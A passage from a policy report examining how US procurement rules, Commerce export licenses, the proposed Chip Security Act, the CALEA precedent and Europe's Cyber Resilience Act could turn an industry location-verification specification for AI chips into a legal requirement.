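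Federal agencies can require a security feature in the products they buy. In 2007 the Pentagon began requiring a TPM in new computers where one was available, years before most private buyers cared about the chip. An agency could likewise require the AI chips it buys to meet an OCP location specification. A contractor that lied about complying could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, a much stronger sanction than losing an OCP label.

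But agencies alone probably buy too few accelerators to change a chipmaker's plans, and cloud companies usually serve agencies from data centers in the United States, where diversion abroad is less of a concern. A neocloud in Malaysia with no federal business could ignore the requirement.

Congress can extend procurement rules beyond the product an agency buys. Section 889 of the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei equipment, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the contract. A similar clause for accelerators could cover those an American cloud company runs in Dublin. It would still not cover the foreign companies that concern export officials most.

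### Export licenses and the November rule

The Commerce Department can attach conditions to an export license without a new law, and its licensing policy already includes outside testing. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, allows case-by-case review of applications to sell chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China. One condition is that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips' performance. Commerce could add a location check as another condition, and an OCP specification could describe what the laboratory should test.

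The department's newest rule creates many more occasions for such conditions. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely through data centers in third countries. It took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, which means that Commerce did not have to seek public comment first. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two main changes for data centers:

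- Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips for a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo.
- They also need one to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient qualifies as an American-headquartered company and the exporter reports the transaction.

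Faisal puts the threshold for significant computing at 12 million points of processing performance. If these are the points that export rules normally use, an H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centers already above it have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

Data centers and exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). A location check would help little with investigating ownership, but it would be more useful for the five added countries, where Commerce says it is concerned that chips will be diverted.

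BIS's announcement mentions no industry standard, and the changes Morrison Foerster lists rely on licenses and reports. But Commerce could now offer easier approval to a Malaysian data center whose accelerators respond to location challenges. Some evidence suggests this would work. Richard Rudometkin is a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a Malaysian hub. He told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped customers get approved.

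Exporters that violate the rules risk criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation. A license condition is therefore much stronger than anything OCP or a private buyer can impose. But it is easier to change than a law, so a chipmaker that redesigned its products to meet a license condition would be relying on Commerce to keep it.

### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, would give Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. Commerce would decide which of about four acceptable kinds to require.

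The bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a revised version for the House defense bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would accept any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations by an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organization Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
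- pings through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

An "attestation" here is a company's formal statement, not a chip's cryptographic signature. The California company could certify that it keeps the chips in its Dublin tray under continuous, secure control, including during repair and disposal, and if Commerce accepted this, the tray would need no location check. The November rule also treats American-headquartered companies more leniently, so the hyperscalers, which have the most votes on OCP's Steering Committee, may need a location specification least. Nvidia and AMD have a greater need for one because they sell to foreign companies that can't use either exception as easily.

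The requirements have become looser since Huizenga introduced the bill:

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year | Commerce may include one |
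| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

An August 2025 version from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) required a mechanism "that permits location verification", while the later texts allow location verification as one option. Rehman suspects that industry pressure produced the longer deadlines, and objects that periodic audits give owners time to move incriminating equipment. Commerce could meet this objection by requiring surprise audits.

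The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a limit on where a chip will run, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. It therefore offers no support for mandatory licensing, though it leaves Commerce's other powers intact. It covers both the chips and computers containing them, so it would affect server makers too. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

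Two other provisions would help a location specification. Commerce could keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, and could require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. That record would give auditors the independent list that an attested inventory lacks. Commerce would also have to tell Congress whether it recommended looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms. Looser controls are the reward OCP's members would most want, but Commerce could decline to recommend them. It could also waive the act's requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and if other export powers could not solve the problem.

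OCP would have little time to write a specification. If the president signed the bill on December 20, 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by July 18, 2027, propose its rule by September 16 and finish it by December 20 under the June text's deadlines. Caliptra took about a year and a half to go from its first public draft to version 1.0. The June text also limits the first requirements to techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. A specification for pings could qualify, but one that depended on new technology would probably have to wait until Commerce required the stronger mechanisms, which might not happen until late 2030.

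The bill has moved slowly through Congress. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add three export-control measures to the defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed competing versions of the defense bill, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares. According to Faisal, the last approval the three measures needed was from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Scott had not signaled his support before December, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

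As of December 5, 2026, the act is not law and the final text of the defense bill is not public. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances look good. Faisal describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that it still allows a choice of mechanisms. Senator Elizabeth Warren describes a stricter requirement, that every exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

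The long title of the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) directed Commerce to "issue standards" itself. The June text directs the department to consult industry and outside experts and follow "best practices", but does not name a standards body.

### How a private specification enters US law

Commerce could still put an OCP specification into its rule through incorporation by reference. The regulation names a private document, which then has the same legal force as text printed in the Federal Register. Agencies routinely do this with fire codes and engineering standards. The Office of the Federal Register must approve the incorporation, and the document must be reasonably available to the people it affects. OCP could easily meet the availability requirement because it publishes its specifications for free.

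The regulation must also identify an exact edition. If Commerce incorporated version 1.0 of a location specification and OCP then fixed a security flaw in version 1.1, version 1.0 would remain the legal requirement until Commerce amended its rule. Commerce could reduce this problem by incorporating only the parts least likely to change, such as the message format and the maximum reply time.

Export rules already give weight to private standards. They classify cryptography as "non-standard" if it is unpublished and no recognized standards body, such as the IETF, has adopted it. Products that use non-standard cryptography face additional requirements.

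The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 goes further by directing agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless this would be impractical or conflict with other law. The White House budget office defines such a body in its Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, by five criteria. OCP's published policies and its September 2025 committee roster meet them unevenly:

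| Criterion | What the circular expects | How OCP compares |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part on fair terms, in a transparent process | Mostly meets it: calls and mailing lists are open, but votes in committee elections start at $25,000 a year |
| Balance | A broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating | Weak: three hyperscalers employed half the Steering Committee |
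| Due process | Public procedures, adequate notice, time to review drafts, fair handling of disputes | Partly meets it: the procedures are public, but say little about resolving objections |
| Appeals | An impartial way to challenge procedural failures | No process in the operating policy |
| Consensus | General agreement, after fair consideration of objections | The policy uses the word without defining it, and sets no threshold for approving a specification |

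OCP therefore probably does not qualify, unless its bylaws fill the gaps. It could add an appeals process and a voting threshold with a few pages of text. Balance would be harder to achieve, because the hyperscalers would have to give up some influence to server makers, smaller cloud companies and perhaps independent security experts.

Commerce could still use an OCP specification. The circular allows agencies to use private standards from outside the consensus process, so OCP would lose only the legal preference for consensus standards. But a rule based on OCP's specification would be easier to attack, because critics could say that Commerce had let the largest owners of AI chips decide how it would check them.

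OCP could also take the specification to a more formal standards body, as TCG did with the TPM specification, which became the international standard ISO/IEC 11889. The extra review would take time, and a Chinese delegation to that body could object to a location check more effectively than any Chinese company can at OCP.

### The 1994 wiretapping law

Congress has given industry a formal role in designing a surveillance requirement before. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 required telephone companies to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to police with legal authorization. Police could not dictate the equipment's design. A company that met a public standard from an industry association or standards body counted as compliant, a protection known as a safe harbor. If industry wrote no standard, or if anyone considered the standard deficient,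 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could set the technical requirements.

The process worked, but slowly:

1. In December 1997 the Telecommunications Industry Association and a partner body published the standard, J-STD-025.
2. In 1998 the Justice Department and the FBI asked the FCC to add nine functions. A privacy group, the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that the standard already went too far, partly because it included the location of mobile phones at the start and end of calls.
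3. In 1999 the FCC kept the location function and added six of the nine that the FBI wanted.
4. In 2000 a federal appeals court threw out four of those six because the FCC had not justified them properly, but upheld the location function.
5. In 2002 the FCC restored the four with a fuller explanation.

A safe harbor in the Chip Security Act would give Nvidia and AMD a strong reason to finish an OCP specification. CALEA's safe harbor didn't require the industry body to be balanced or hear appeals, so OCP could have qualified under it. The Act's June text contains no safe harbor, but Commerce could create something similar in its regulation by declaring that chips meeting a named specification satisfy the ping option.

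The main danger is that companies would write the weakest standard they could. The FBI thought the telephone industry had done roughly that. The right to petition the FCC addressed this problem, but the dispute ended seven and a half years after the law passed. Petrie and Aarne expect older AI chips to stop being useful for the most advanced work in less time than that. Commerce would therefore need the power to impose a provisional standard during such a dispute.

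Telephone companies also had less to lose than chipmakers. They served mostly American customers, who could not switch to a foreign network, and Congress authorized $500 million to help them modify existing equipment. A chipmaker that sells in Malaysia or Brazil has customers who could buy elsewhere, and the June text includes no such funding.

### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has stricter rules about who may write the standards. From December 11, 2027, most hardware and software sold in the EU will have to meet its security requirements. A manufacturer can show compliance by following a harmonised standard, written at the European Commission's request by one of three recognized European bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI). Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard, authorities must presume that a product that meets the standard also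 meets the legal requirements the standard covers. National authorities can still investigate the product, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

| | Who writes the technical text | What following it earns | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA | Industry associations or standards bodies | Safe harbor | The FCC, after a petition |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Recognized European bodies, at the Commission's request | Presumption of compliance | The Commission, which can write common specifications if suitable standards do not arrive |
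| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Commerce | No stated protection | Commerce |

OCP cannot write a harmonised standard itself, so one of the European bodies would have to adopt its work. Its existing security documents are good candidates, because the act and S.O.L.I.D. both cover topics such as secure updates and known vulnerabilities. Manufacturers of some products with security functions, including certain processors, can also avoid an outside assessment by following a harmonised standard in full. A chipmaker could save money if the European standards matched the OCP requirements it already meets.

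A location check fits the act poorly. The act protects a product's users, limits the data a product may process to what it needs, and requires manufacturers to let users permanently erase their data and settings. An accelerator in Dublin that had to report to the US Commerce Department and keep a permanent identity might conflict with those duties, depending on what the chip reported and what Europeans counted as the user's data. An optional check under the owner's control would be much easier to defend. The June text of the Chip Security Act partly addresses this by requiring Commerce to explain how its rule would apply in countries with data privacy or data localization laws.
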